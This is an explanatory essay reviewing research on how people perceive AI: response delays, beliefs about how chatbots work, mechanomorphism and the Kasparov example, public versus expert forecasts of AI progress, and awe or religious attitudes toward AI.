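Some researchers have deliberately slowed algorithms down to give users time to think. In the StatCast experiments, people only read about delays. Someone who actually waits for an answer can use the time to form their own opinion, and may then judge the advice better.

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, tested whether waiting helps people in this way. They argued that speed is a sensible goal for a word processor but may be the wrong one for an algorithm that helps decide whether to consider a prisoner for parole. They found, as the title states, that people assessed the slower algorithm's accuracy better. This need not conflict with the results for StatCast, because Efendić and colleagues measured how accurate people thought a prediction was. Better assessment means that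 people's opinions are closer to the truth, so they think more of a good algorithm and less of a bad one.

*The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion* (Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues, 2023) reports a directly conflicting result. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to take advice from an algorithm, even a good one. The researchers paid 116 students to do tasks with advice from an AI that responded after a short or a long time. Some tasks required quick, intuitive thinking and others slow, deliberate thinking. The students showed less algorithm aversion when the AI took longer to respond, on both kinds of task.

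The result is hard to reconcile with the football forecasts, where people with money at stake preferred the fast predictions. It also doesn't fit a simple version of the difficulty account, in which a delay should help mainly with more demanding tasks. However, that account depends on how difficult people think the task is for the machine, and a task that takes a person deliberate thought may be easy for a computer. The experiment was also much smaller than the combined StatCast studies, with 116 students spread over four combinations of delay and task.

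### Waiting for a chatbot

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of delays with a working chatbot. 240 US adults who used AI assistants at least once a month each did three tasks with help from GPT-4o, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. About half had creative tasks, such as writing a slogan or filling in the missing middle of an article. The others had advice tasks, such as helping a colleague who could not concentrate at home or improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become an artist.

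The researchers randomly assigned each person to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every answer began. The software created this wait by holding back the model's answer until the time was up. The text then appeared at the same speed for everyone, so only the wait differed between groups. That speed, 25 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of a word), is faster than any person can type. During the wait, the screen showed a pulsing cursor and no message about thinking.

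After the three tasks, participants rated the chatbot's answers on seven qualities, from 1 to 7. Thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 in the 2-second group, 6.09 in the 9-second group and 6.11 in the 20-second group. Usefulness was highest in the 9-second group, at 6.44, compared with 6.19 in the 2-second group. According to the paper's abstract, the 2-second group found the answers less useful than both other groups did, but only the difference between the 2-second and 9-second groups was statistically significant. Delay had no significant effect on ratings of the answers' clarity and relevance, the chatbot's apparent understanding of the task, trust in its information or whether it met expectations.

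The effect on thoughtfulness is modest. The 9-second group's average rating was 0.33 points higher than the 2-second group's. The standard deviations were 1.18 for the 2-second group and 0.90 for the 9-second group, or about 1.05 when pooled, which gives a standardized difference of about 0.31. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the 9-second group would give a higher rating than one from the 2-second group about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

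The size of the effect is also uncertain. A conventional 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about two-thirds of a point. Tan and colleagues used a rank-based test, which suits lopsided ratings like these better and gave stronger evidence of a difference (p = 0.008). But they tested seven qualities, and testing more qualities makes it more likely that an effect will appear by chance. After a strict correction for this, the overall result for thoughtfulness (p = 0.007) would be borderline significant, and the one for usefulness (p = 0.028) would not be significant.

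The Neuroscience News headline *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* is fair, but the article goes beyond the finding when it warns that people who equate a longer wait with higher quality may trust slower systems too much. The researchers raise the same concern in their paper. The concern is reasonable, but this experiment does not support it, since average trust stayed between 5.80 and 6.19 in every condition and delay had no significant effect on it.

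People also sent about as many prompts and copied about as much text whether they waited 2 seconds or 20. The kind of task mattered more, as people with creative tasks sent 6.2 prompts on average and those with advice tasks sent 5.1.

Tan and colleagues also asked whether participants had noticed a delay. About 27% of the 2-second group, 66% of the 9-second group and 82% of the 20-second group said yes. When the 140 people who had noticed one described how it affected them, 63 said it made little or no difference. Another 43 took the wait as a sign that the AI was "thinking" or "processing", and some of them therefore expected a better answer. About 14% suspected a technical problem, such as a bad connection, most often after the longest waits.

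The researchers counted "thinking" and "processing" together, although they are quite different explanations. One participant who had waited 20 seconds assumed that the AI took a while because its answer contained a lot of information. That is an ordinary belief about computers and doesn't require seeing a mind in the machine. The 43 people therefore include some who were anthropomorphizing and some who were not, and the published counts do not separate them.

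The researchers did not rate the quality of the answers independently, so the results cannot show which group judged the chatbot correctly. The 2-second group may have underrated it because it answered quickly, or the others may have overrated it because it answered slowly. But the same model served all three groups, so some of the difference between their judgments had nothing to do with the chatbot's abilities.

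### Why a delay hurts an algorithm but helps a chatbot

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked different questions. Efendić and colleagues mainly asked about accuracy. Tan and colleagues found their clearest effect on thoughtfulness, which is closer to effort, and Efendić's participants also thought that a slow algorithm had made more effort. In the chatbot experiment, the ratings closest to accuracy were trust and understanding, and delay affected neither. People may well take a pause by any machine as a sign of effort without concluding that its answer is right. The exception is usefulness, which rose after a moderate wait, though the evidence for that is weaker.

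The type of task could explain some of the remaining difference. Predicting sales looks like a calculation, which most people think is easy for a computer. Writing a slogan or advising a friend may seem harder, and effort would then be a good sign. This explanation fits the experiments in which Efendić and colleagues varied difficulty. But Tan and colleagues did not ask how hard people thought the tasks were for the chatbot, and the effect of delay did not differ significantly between creative and advice tasks.

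Another possible explanation is conversation. People pause before they speak, and listeners naturally connect a pause with the thoughtful answer that follows. Chatbot users may do the same because chatbots take turns as people do, whereas StatCast only delivered a forecast. Tan and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, and also cite research in which users of image generators thought that a longer wait meant the AI was "thinking harder". But image generators don't hold a conversation in the usual sense, and people also preferred slow predictions from StatCast when the task was difficult, so a delay can count in a machine's favour without any conversation. None of these experiments tested the explanation properly by presenting the same advice, with the same delays, in a chat window and in a plain report.

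Users may also have learned from experience that slower chatbots give better answers. Many chatbots now offer a choice between a quick answer and a slower mode that first produces a long series of intermediate steps, some of them visible to the user. The slower mode is often more accurate on hard problems. Someone who knows this and thinks better of a slow answer is applying a fairly good rule about current products rather than projecting human habits onto the machine. The rule failed in the experiment only because the researchers had added the delay themselves.

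Familiarity with such models cannot be the whole explanation. In an experiment Lebedeva and colleagues published in 2023, before these modes were common, students were already more willing to take advice from a slow AI. GPT-4o is not such a model either, and the test screen showed no reasoning. But all participants in the chatbot experiment regularly used AI assistants, and some may have applied what they had learned elsewhere. Comparing people who use the slower modes with people who don't would help to settle this. So would adding a label such as "analyzing your request", which increased people's trust in a system in other research cited by Tan and colleagues.

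The experiments also differ in how participants encountered speed. Those who judged StatCast usually read a description of its speed, and most of them compared fast and slow predictions side by side. Each chatbot user sat through real delays, all of the same length. A real wait could improve people's judgement by giving them time to reflect, as Park and colleagues hoped, but this seems to have mattered little here. Only five people said they had used the time productively, for example to plan their next question.

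The different questions and the supposed difficulty of the task are the explanations with the most evidence. Conversation and familiarity are plausible but untested. If familiarity matters, the effect would change over time. If the best models become fast, users may stop expecting a good answer to take a while, and may again see a long pause as a fault.

### Does speed make a machine seem dangerous?

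None of the experiments described here measured how dangerous a machine seemed or whether its speed affected people's view of AI in general. The closest measures were trust and willingness to use a prediction, which concern the risk of relying on one product. Those results were mixed, since people avoided slow football forecasts but trusted a slow chatbot as much as a fast one.

Research on movement suggests that great speed could make an AI seem either less malicious or more so. Students saw the least mind in the fastest robots, and a machine that seems mindless may also seem unable to want to hurt anyone. But students rated fast pedestrians as more scheming than those moving at normal speed, by 4.47 to 3.92. If people react to machines the same way, a very fast AI could seem more sinister but less thoughtful.

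The delays in these experiments are also a poor guide to how people would react to the speeds that matter most for danger. People are used to waiting 2 or 20 seconds for each other. An AI system that does a week's work in an hour is much further from human speed, and its users may see only the finished result. To learn how that affects people's fears, researchers would have to show them the same work done at different speeds and ask separately how capable the system seems, what it seems to want and how much harm it could do.

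## Why do people judge machines to be primitive?

People judge machines to be primitive for several reasons. Some picture a chatbot as a store of ready-made answers, which would need little thought to respond. Some want certain abilities to remain uniquely human. Others hold a stereotype of machines as rigid and literal. The judgment can also be accurate, since AI systems still fail at many tasks. However, the public as a whole rates AI higher than these reasons might suggest.

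### How people think a chatbot works

*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalyses the full published data from a survey about AI that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran with 2,301 US adults in August 2025. Most respondents (86%) correctly said that a chatbot writes and answers questions with text, but far fewer knew what happens when someone asks it a question.

| What the AI is doing when it answers | Share who chose this |
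|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person in the background writes | 6% |

People had similar ideas about how AI learns to write. Thirty-nine percent chose the most accurate option, that it had read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

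The database and the script are good descriptions of older programs. A library catalogue looks up stored records, and ELIZA followed a script. A large language model instead splits the user's text into tokens, turns them into numbers and passes these through a network with billions of adjustable values. The network calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

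The adjustable values are set by training. Developers train the network to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, and a program changes the values slightly to make the correct token more probable. They then train it further on questions and tasks, rewarding good answers. The finished network contains no list of answers, although it can reproduce passages that appeared often in its training text. Many chatbots can also search the web and add the results to their input, so people who think a chatbot looks things up are partly right about some products.

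The survey treats "guessing what words should come next" as the correct answer. That description is accurate but incomplete, and it can make a system sound more primitive than it is because it leaves out the work needed to produce the output. Someone can know that a chatbot predicts words without knowing what it can do. For example, to continue the line "417 × 23 =" correctly, a network that didn't see this problem in training needs some way to work out that the answer is 9,591.

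People who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database may underrate its intelligence and overrate its reliability. A machine that only retrieves stored answers could never solve a new problem, so it would seem unintelligent. But a stored answer sounds like one that somebody has checked, and Mishra worries that people who hold this belief will trust chatbots too much. Only 51% of respondents knew that these systems make things up. Mishra does not compare people's beliefs about how chatbots work with their opinion of AI's abilities, so both effects remain guesses.

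Using chatbots seems to do little to correct people's misconceptions about how AI works. A chat window gives users hardly any information about the system behind it. Among regular users, 27% chose word-guessing and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. Users were also slightly less likely than non-users to know that AI makes things up (49% against 52%). Frequent users did better, however, on the question about how AI learns to write.

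### When a solved problem stops counting

The term "AI effect" has two meanings. In the older one, a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Minsky described one way this can happen when he remarked that a program seems "merely mechanical" as soon as an observer understands it. In the newer one, which the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin introduced in 2023, news about AI changes what people consider essential to being human.

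According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), Santoro and Monin noticed before they started their research that people sounded defensive when discussing AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best Go players. The conversation would turn to what AI could not yet do. Monin said that with each new advance, people repeated that this was "not real intelligence" but only mimicry and pattern matching. He objected that people also learn by imitation and rely on faulty shortcuts.

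Forecasters have used the same argument. In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 277 experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median estimate was a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Many of the doubters thought language models were the wrong kind of system for the job. One wrote that a "pattern matching paradigm doesn't extend to the deep creativity required".

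In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs. OpenAI had released a solution to another of the problems, Navier–Stokes, in September.

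These results count against the argument that language models are the wrong kind of system. They don't show that 20% was a bad estimate, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. A doubter could reply that the proof didn't need deep creativity after all, which would be an example of the older AI effect.

Changing the standard is sometimes justified. People used to treat chess as a test of intelligence because a person who plays it brilliantly is usually clever in other ways too. Then programs appeared that could beat any human at chess but do nothing else. It was reasonable to conclude that chess is a poor test of general intelligence in a machine, and that people had believed in it because they projected human traits onto machines. Changing the standard becomes a bias if critics do it after every success, so that no result could count in the machine's favour. They can guard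 against this by saying in advance what would change their minds. The doubters in the LEAP survey did roughly that, which is why their argument can be checked.

### Protecting what is special about humans

Santoro and Monin suspected that people might feel AI threatens their identity as well as their jobs. Social identity theory holds that people define their own group partly by contrast with other groups. If AI becomes one of those groups, people may start to define humanity by what AI lacks.

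The researchers listed 20 human attributes. They thought AI shared ten of them, such as using language, using logic, remembering things and recognizing faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs, being moral and feeling love. They checked this division with 200 people, who rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, but only slightly more capable on the shared ones.

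About 800 other people then read an article about either advances in AI ("The Artificial Intelligence Revolution") or the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. The result held in further experiments, including one in which the researchers simply told people that AI was improving. The whole project had five studies and 5,111 participants.

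Santoro and Monin had also expected people who read about AI to see the attributes it shares with humans, such as logic and language, as less essential to being human. But these people considered them as essential as others did. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin add that they collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they ask whether people who now use such systems routinely still feel threatened.

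These experiments support only part of the idea that people look down on machines to protect their own status. They measured opinions about humans, and a person can decide that love matters more than he thought without thinking less of computers. Something other than threat could also explain the results. An article about AI leads readers to compare machines with people and notice the differences, which an article about trees hardly does. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have people read about another group that differs from humans but does not compete with them.

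Experiments on art come closer to measuring how people judge machines. *Defending Humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,708 people in total. Participants saw the same artworks labelled as made by either a human or AI. They liked a work less, found it less creative and felt less awe at it when it carried the AI label. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

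The works were identical, so their quality cannot explain the difference. But people may prefer human art for reasons unrelated to a machine's ability. A forged painting loses most of its value when the forgery is discovered, even if nobody could tell it from the original, because buyers care who made it and why. The lower ratings for creativity are harder to explain this way, unless people think a creative work has to express something its maker meant. If they do, the ratings partly reflect how they define "creative". The link with beliefs about human creativity suggests that some participants either used the word this way or were defending a view of humans that the artwork threatened.

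### Kasparov and the missing intuition

Mechanomorphism is the expectation that a machine will be rigid, literal and uncreative. The essay *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates it with the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

In 1989, after two leading grandmasters had lost games to computers, an interviewer asked Kasparov whether a computer would ever be world champion. "Ridiculous!" he answered. "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He said no program would surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. He asked the interviewer to picture a machine writing a novel or replacing him as interviewer.

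In February 1996 Kasparov played an early version of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. In the first game the computer pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it. The sacrifice broke up his own pawns and opened the board, and he thought he might have played it himself. But he had believed a computer could not judge such long-term consequences. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move", and he lost the game. For the rest of the match he avoided giving the computer any concrete goal to calculate towards, and he won the match with three wins to one. He decided that Deep Blue had some intelligence, of "an inefficient, inflexible kind", and that he had a few years left. In 1997 he lost a match to an improved version.

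Deep Blue considered each legal move, each possible reply and so on, many moves ahead. It scored the positions at the end of these sequences with a fairly simple formula, then chose the move that led to the best position it could force against strong replies. It examined well over a hundred million positions every second. If giving up a pawn led to an advantage several moves later, the scores reflected that advantage and the program gave up the pawn, without any intuition about pawns or concept of a sacrifice.

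*If Anyone Builds It* explains that Kasparov went wrong by picturing a chess computer as a human player with something taken away. He expected it to make the moves that feel logical to a person and miss the ones that feel inspired. A human without intuition would play badly, because people can examine only a few positions and need intuition to choose which ones. Deep Blue did not have that limit, so it did not need human intuition to compensate. The essay compares this with a robot arm, which has no blood but does not fail as a human arm without blood would.

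On this account, mechanomorphism and anthropomorphism both mistakenly assume that a mind can only work the way a human mind does. People who see a machine play chess well may therefore conclude that it is like a person, while those who know it is unlike a person may conclude that it can't play well. Kasparov did both, and when the machine surprised him, his highest praise for its move was to call it "human".

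The common belief that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist rests on a similar assumption. The belief may turn out to be true, but it doesn't follow from how human therapists work.

The story is limited as evidence because the essay's account of what Kasparov had in mind in 1989 is an acknowledged guess, and the chosen example is a prediction that failed. Confident predictions that machines will succeed also fail. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) quotes one expert who calls an AI executive's forecast about automated coding "a fantastic dud", and another who complains that Elon Musk has been promising driverless cars for ages.

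Kasparov's picture of the machine was also useful for a time. In 1996 he worked out what the program was searching for, steered the game away from it and won. He was right that intuition helps. Today's best chess programs, which are much stronger than Deep Blue, combine search with a neural network that evaluates a position without calculating further moves. But he mistook a weakness of the computers he knew for a permanent feature of machines.

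### How capable does the public think AI is?

Polls show that people are divided about AI's abilities. If most people underrated machines in these ways, we would expect polls to show a low opinion instead. In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI is currently better or worse at thinking than the average person. 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. The margin of error is about four points, so neither side clearly leads.

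Respondents also compared AI with different kinds of people. Those who said that AI thinks better than a toddler outnumbered those who said it thinks worse by 45 percentage points. AI's lead was 27 points over a high school student, two over a computer programmer and one over a college professor. Some of the answers had little to do with AI, as people were generally quick to rank it above politicians of the other party. Respondents said that AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump by 52% to 19%, and better than Joe Biden by 51% to 17%.

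Their opinion of AI depended on the type of question it had to answer.

| Questions that require | AI is better than people | AI is worse than people |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

Mechanomorphism would produce this order, with facts at the top and creativity at the bottom, and so would a belief that chatbots look up answers in a database. But the order could also reflect experience, if people have seen chatbots give good explanations and write dull poems. People who use AI a lot were more likely than others to rate it above humans on all three. They may have learned what it can do, or they may use it more because they already thought highly of it.

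The word "thinking" also makes the poll's results hard to interpret. Someone who believes that machines don't think at all may answer "worse" however well the machines perform, even in a comparison with a toddler. The poll cannot distinguish this view from a low estimate of what AI can do.

Forecasts avoid this problem because people can later check whether they came true. The LEAP survey puts the same questions to experts and the public. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts from its first three rounds in 2025. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of them, more in 21%, and about the same in 9%. The typical gap was modest. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert would forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time. The public even gave a slightly higher chance than experts to a scenario of rapid progress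 by 2030 (26% against 23%).

The list of highlights on public opinion in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* greatly exaggerates the gap between experts and the public. It states that experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. The expert figure should be 18%, the median given in both the original survey and the main text of the same chapter.

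It is too early to say whether the public's forecast or the experts' was closer. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the estimated share of work hours assisted by generative AI, based on workers' own reports, rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. By the end of 2030, the share will reach about 12%, close to the public's forecast, if it keeps rising by the same number of points each quarter, or about 19%, close to the experts', if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. The forecast is also an imperfect measure of what people think AI can do, because employers may be slow to adopt a tool that works well.

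A question about software more directly measures how capable people think AI is. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked when an AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median answer of 2030 from experts and 2037 from the public. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2028.

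The panel also predicted how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was only 18 minutes below the experts'.

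Professional AI researchers also underestimate AI. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher reviews predictions made on January 14, 2026 for the rest of the year. Within about a month, the software predictions already seemed much too conservative. The researcher presumably did not think of AI as a database or a failed human. People can underestimate a rapidly improving technology without any prejudice against machines, because they expect the next year to resemble the last.

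### When is "primitive" a fair judgement?

A low rating is fair if it describes how a current system performs on the task in question. People have plenty of grounds for such ratings because AI's abilities are uneven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's report on the results, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly at coding but were weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

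Training is part of the reason. Developers improve models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easiest where a computer can check the result, as with code or a mathematical proof. Nobody can check so quickly whether a new direction for research was a good choice. This gives some support to people who rate AI higher on facts than on creativity. But it doesn't match the stereotype of a machine very well, since a computer could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and finding one would not be routine work.

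A judgement becomes unfair when it goes beyond the performance that prompted it. The labelled artworks are a clear case, at least where people rated the skill in a work lower only because of who they thought had made it. More often, people conclude too much from a real failure. A user who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word has good reason not to trust it with counting letters. One would also doubt that a person who made that mistake could write a working program, but a language model that miscounts letters may program well. It reads text as tokens, which often contain several letters, so spelling can be hard for it in a way that it isn't for people.

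People also sometimes overestimate a model because it does one task well. A model's success with a proof is a poor reason to trust its advice on which problem to study next, and a critic who calls it primitive at choosing research problems may be right.

Even a fair judgement can go out of date within weeks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, when its survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best model on METR's software tests could complete tasks of about an hour and a half at an 80% success rate. Less than three weeks later, Mythos managed tasks twice as long.

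A manager who tried the best model available in early April and found it too unreliable for three-hour programming tasks was right. By mid-May, anyone who still thought so was underrating the best model METR had measured, although that model failed at about one such task in five. Someone who had never tried a model and was sure that no machine could do such work was close to the truth in April only by luck, and had the same opinion in May.

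## Why do some people treat AI with awe or reverence?

People often feel awe at AI because it performs tasks that seem to need human qualities and they cannot see how it does so. They can feel awe even if they don't think AI is very capable. Discussions of the subject often fail to distinguish awe from three other responses.

Awe is the feeling of meeting something too vast or strange to fit one's understanding of the world. Deference means letting a machine's advice override one's own judgement or another person's. Religious use means using a chatbot for a religious purpose, such as explaining a passage of scripture. Worship means treating the AI itself as divine. Each can occur without the others. For example, a rabbi who reads out a sermon written by ChatGPT may feel no awe at it, and a driver who follows a navigation app against their own judgement defers to it without worshipping it.

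Researchers have measured awe of AI in large surveys, but these were designed to compare groups of people and do not show what share of the public feels it. Experiments on deference to AI have given conflicting results. Religious chatbots seem to have many users, though much of the information about them comes from journalists. The evidence that people worship AI consists of one short-lived church, some devotional posts and many jokes.

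### AI as magic

The seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) mostly found that people who know less about AI want to use it more. When the researchers asked 301 people online what they expected, 64% thought that people who know more about AI would want to use it more, and 17% thought the opposite. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

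The first study compared AI expertise and attitudes to AI in 27 countries. The researchers measured expertise with an index that counts such things as AI-related job titles, coursework and programming activity. For attitudes, they used an Ipsos poll from late 2021, which asked whether people agreed with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make my life easier". Average agreement with four statements ranged from 37% to 80% across countries. If one country had twice the expertise score of another, its agreement was typically about 6 percentage points lower, or about 4 points lower after the researchers adjusted for life expectancy, education and income.

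This is weak evidence about individuals, because a country can have many AI engineers while most of its people know little about AI. A worried person could also agree with one of the four statements, the forecast that AI will profoundly change daily life.

The other studies tested individuals. In one, 234 students answered 25 questions about AI and algorithms, then read a short report written by ChatGPT. They rated how much they would use such a tool for four assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its work as written). Students with ten more correct answers gave ratings about half a point lower on average. In another study, of 401 people, those who knew less about AI reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge and readiness to adopt new technology.

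Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to AI seeming magical to people who know little about it. These people may assume that a program needs a sense of humour to predict which jokes people will find funny, which would be astonishing in a machine. People who know that a program can find patterns in past ratings of jokes have less reason to be astonished.

To test the explanation, the researchers surveyed 1,006 US adults. Participants rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, including making up a funny story and suggesting what to do on a date. Participants who scored lower on the knowledge test found AI more magical and were more open to having it do the tasks.

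The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between correct answers and preference for AI was accounted for by perceived magic. For each extra correct answer, preference for AI was 0.10 points lower on a seven-point scale. Perceived magic accounted for between 0.01 and 0.03 of those points, or roughly 10% to 30%, so most of the link must have had other causes.

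A further study of 1,000 people added questions about awe, such as whether thinking about AI gave them goosebumps. Participants also rated how capable AI was of tasks such as composing a song or driving a car, and how much they feared its effect on humanity. The table shows how average ratings differed between people who got five more questions right on the 17-question test and those who got five fewer.

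| Rating from 1 to 7 | Difference with five more correct answers |
|---|---|
| Openness to AI products | −0.20 |
| AI seems magical | −0.65 |
| Awe at AI | −0.70 |
| AI is capable | +0.35 |
| Fear of AI's effect on humanity | −0.45 |

This time, perceived magic and awe together could account for the whole link between knowledge and openness to AI, although that link was small.

People who knew less about AI felt more awe at it but rated it less capable. The difference in capability ratings did not appear in a follow-up survey of 203 people, who rated AI on 26 tasks. In another follow-up, with 202 people, those who knew less thought it less ethical to give AI those tasks. None of these results suggests that awe depends on a high estimate of what AI can do. Someone may be amazed that a machine can write songs at all without thinking the songs are good.

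### When knowledge makes people more willing

The link between knowing little about AI and being open to it depends on the task. When 1,099 people gave their preferences for 26 tasks, the link was weaker for tasks that other people had judged more objective or less dependent on distinctively human qualities.

The last study made this comparison more carefully, using ten pairs of tasks, with each pair from the same field. Half of the 1,006 participants judged tasks that seemed to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, inventing a recipe that represents a culture and counselling the dying. The others judged tasks such as checking a news outlet's facts, adapting a recipe to feed 75 to 100 people and analysing medical test results. In the first group, preference for AI was 0.12 points lower for each extra correct answer on the knowledge test. In the second group, it was 0.08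 points higher. People who knew more about AI were more selective about its use, rather than opposed to it in general.

The theory of perceived magic predicts this reversal, but careless answering could produce something similar. People who answer at random get few test questions right, and their ratings average out near the middle of the scale. If attentive people mostly prefer humans for the human tasks and AI for the others, careless participants will seem keener on AI for the human tasks and less keen on it for the others. The researchers screened participants with attention checks, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

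The knowledge test could also have contributed slightly to the link. One of its 17 questions was about what AI typically excels at, and "creativity" counted as a wrong answer, so a person impressed by AI's creativity lost a point.

The larger gap is that Tully and colleagues never tested whether teaching people about AI makes it seem less magical. In one supplementary study, 1,032 people read a description of AI-generated music as either "enchanting and magical" or "practical and efficient", then said how likely they would be to have AI write a birthday song for a friend. The magical description did not make people significantly more willing to do so, nor did it significantly change the link between their knowledge of AI and their willingness. Their warning that demystifying AI may make it less appealing is plausible but untested.

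### Does thinking about God make people accept AI's advice?

Awe can come from something other than the machine. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reported that reminders of God made people more willing to consider AI recommendations. Its eight experiments included 2,462 people in total and covered choices ranging from food and films to mutual funds and dental procedures.

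The Fuqua School of Business's *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* describes an experiment in which participants wrote about what God meant to them, and another in which patients in a dental clinic's waiting room heard either music that evoked God or secular music. Keisha Cutright, a marketing professor at Duke University, said the reminders of God brought a strong preference for human advice closer to "50/50" rather than making people prefer AI.

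The proposed explanation is that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advisers. On this account, AI gains because human advice loses some of its advantage, not because people revere the machine. Karataş and Cutright also considered whether AI benefits from seeming as mysterious as God, but their results did not support this.

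In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely repeated the five online experiments and found no effect distinguishable from zero. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists this replication as failed in its entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, which gives correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for four of the experiments. Even a correlation of 0.03 would mean that the reminder of God explained less than a thousandth of the variation in people's reliance on AI.

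Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and said they could not tell why their results differed. Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, proposed that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instructions and on what they already think of AI.

Both suggestions are reasonable, since a person who skips the writing task has not been thinking about God. But they narrow the original claim, and the first is hard to test after the fact. People who write conscientiously about God may differ from those who don't, so comparing only the conscientious ones can undo the benefit of random assignment. A new experiment would have to specify in advance which participants should show the effect.

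The claim that reminders of God make people take more risks also failed to replicate. Researchers had reported the effect in nine studies, but *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* found no such effect in two large replications with 1,104 people. *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences*, a pair of small studies in Japan, gives some independent support to the early step of the explanation, because participants did feel smaller after writing about God. Whether that feeling makes them more open to AI is disputed. For the online experiments, the replications are the better evidence, and they give little reason to think that a brief reminder of God changes whose advice people take.

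Karataş and Cutright also reported supporting data from 53,563 people in 21 countries on the use of automated financial advisers. The failed replications do not affect these data. But people in more and less religious places also differ in other ways, so the data cannot show that thoughts of God were the cause.

### Religious people and moral advice

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) examines whether religious people in general turn to AI more than others, which is a separate question from whether a reminder of God has an effect. The researchers asked 348 US adults in March 2025, and another 347 that September, how often they prayed, attended services and asked a chatbot for moral advice, on scales from "never" to "once a day or more". More religiously active participants asked for advice more often (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33). Religious activity accounted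 for about a tenth of the variation, and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

Reverence for AI explains only a small part of the link between being religious and asking AI for moral advice. Religious people sought moral advice more often from all kinds of sources, including 13 that were neither religious nor AI. This general habit accounted for about 72% of the link in the first survey and 45% in the second. The belief that chatbots are trusted moral authorities accounted for another 21% and 23%.

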